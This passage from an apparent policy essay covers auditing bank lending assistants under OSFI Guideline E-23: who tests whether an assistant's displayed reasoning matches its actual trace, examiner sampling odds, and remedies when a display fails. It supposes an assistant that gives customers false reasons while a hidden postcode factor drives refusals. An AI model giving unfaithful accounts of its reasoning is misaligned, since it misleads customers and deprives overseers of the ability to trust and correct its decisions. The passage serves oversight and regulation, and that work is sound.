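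Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) is going further with *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027 for federally regulated banks and insurers. It counts AI methods as models, including generative ones, so it would cover a Canadian bank's lending assistant. Under the guideline, a model's reviewers should be independent of its developers. The model should be reviewed again after a change to its algorithm, parameters or supporting components, a significant change in the data, or a breach of a performance threshold.

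OSFI also expects banks to record each significant model's version, approved uses, limitations and latest review, and to keep a retired model for a set period as a benchmark or fallback. Keeping the retired model would also help an auditor rerun an old refusal, if the provider cooperated.

Under Guideline E-23, reviewers should confirm that a model's outputs are "appropriately explainable", but the guideline doesn't define a test for this. A bank might argue that a fluent display is enough. Conventional validation might not expose a misleading display, because it concentrates on whether a model predicts well. An assistant could predict defaults accurately, pass validation and still give customers the wrong reasons. A regulator or the bank would have to add a test of the display, but E-23 would provide independent reviewers and clear occasions for repeating it.

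### Who would run the tests?

The bank's validation team has the applications and can make counterfactual changes to them without seeing inside the model. If the bank rents its model, the team can't compare the summary with the trace. The provider can, but it has an interest in the result. An outside laboratory could make the comparison confidentially. Chen and colleagues also want independent auditors to support regulators in sectors such as health care and finance.

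Software may eventually reduce the work of testing. Barez and colleagues describe training a second model to recognise reasoning steps that did not contribute to the answer, using examples where researchers already know which steps those are. It is not yet known whether such a model would learn anything meaningful. For now, it might help a tester choose which traces to read first, but its output shouldn't determine whether a display passes.

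Small banks may struggle to pay for any of this. Banks that use the same assistant could share the cost of the main test, but each would still need its own test because their instructions, lending policies and customers differ. Their regulators could do some of the checking. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), and their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI.

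An examiner could ask for the bank's results and then run 30 private cases. If the display failed 10% of the time, the examiner would find at least one failure about 96% of the time. If it failed 1% of the time, the examiner would find no failures about 74% of the time. This check would therefore expose a badly exaggerated claim, but it couldn't replace the full test.

### What happens when a display fails?

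The remedy should depend on what went wrong. If the summary often leaves out parts of the trace but counterfactual tests reveal no hidden factor, the bank could relabel the display as unchecked notes and stop copying it into letters. Companies will tend to prefer relabelling because it is the cheapest remedy. A regulator should accept it only if the bank has another source of tested reasons to give customers.

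If officers accept more bad recommendations with the display than without it, the bank should remove the text rather than just relabel it. Officers would then see only the recommendation and links to the customer's file.

If the tests show that postcodes are driving refusals, the bank has to stop using the assistant for those decisions. Removing the display would only hide the problem, because the assistant would go on recommending the same refusals. Under OSFI's guideline, banks should already have a contingency plan for model failure. Reasons to retire a model include a severe failure, repeated breaches and excessive overrides. The guideline also allows a bank to approve a model with known weaknesses if it has compensating controls or the staff responsible justify its use. But a justification from the bank's own staff should not be enough to keep a hidden postcode effect in place.

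If the faulty version had been in use for four months, the bank should also rerun the refusals from that period with the stored files and write again to anyone who received a false reason. Without those files, it would know that some of its letters were wrong but not which ones.
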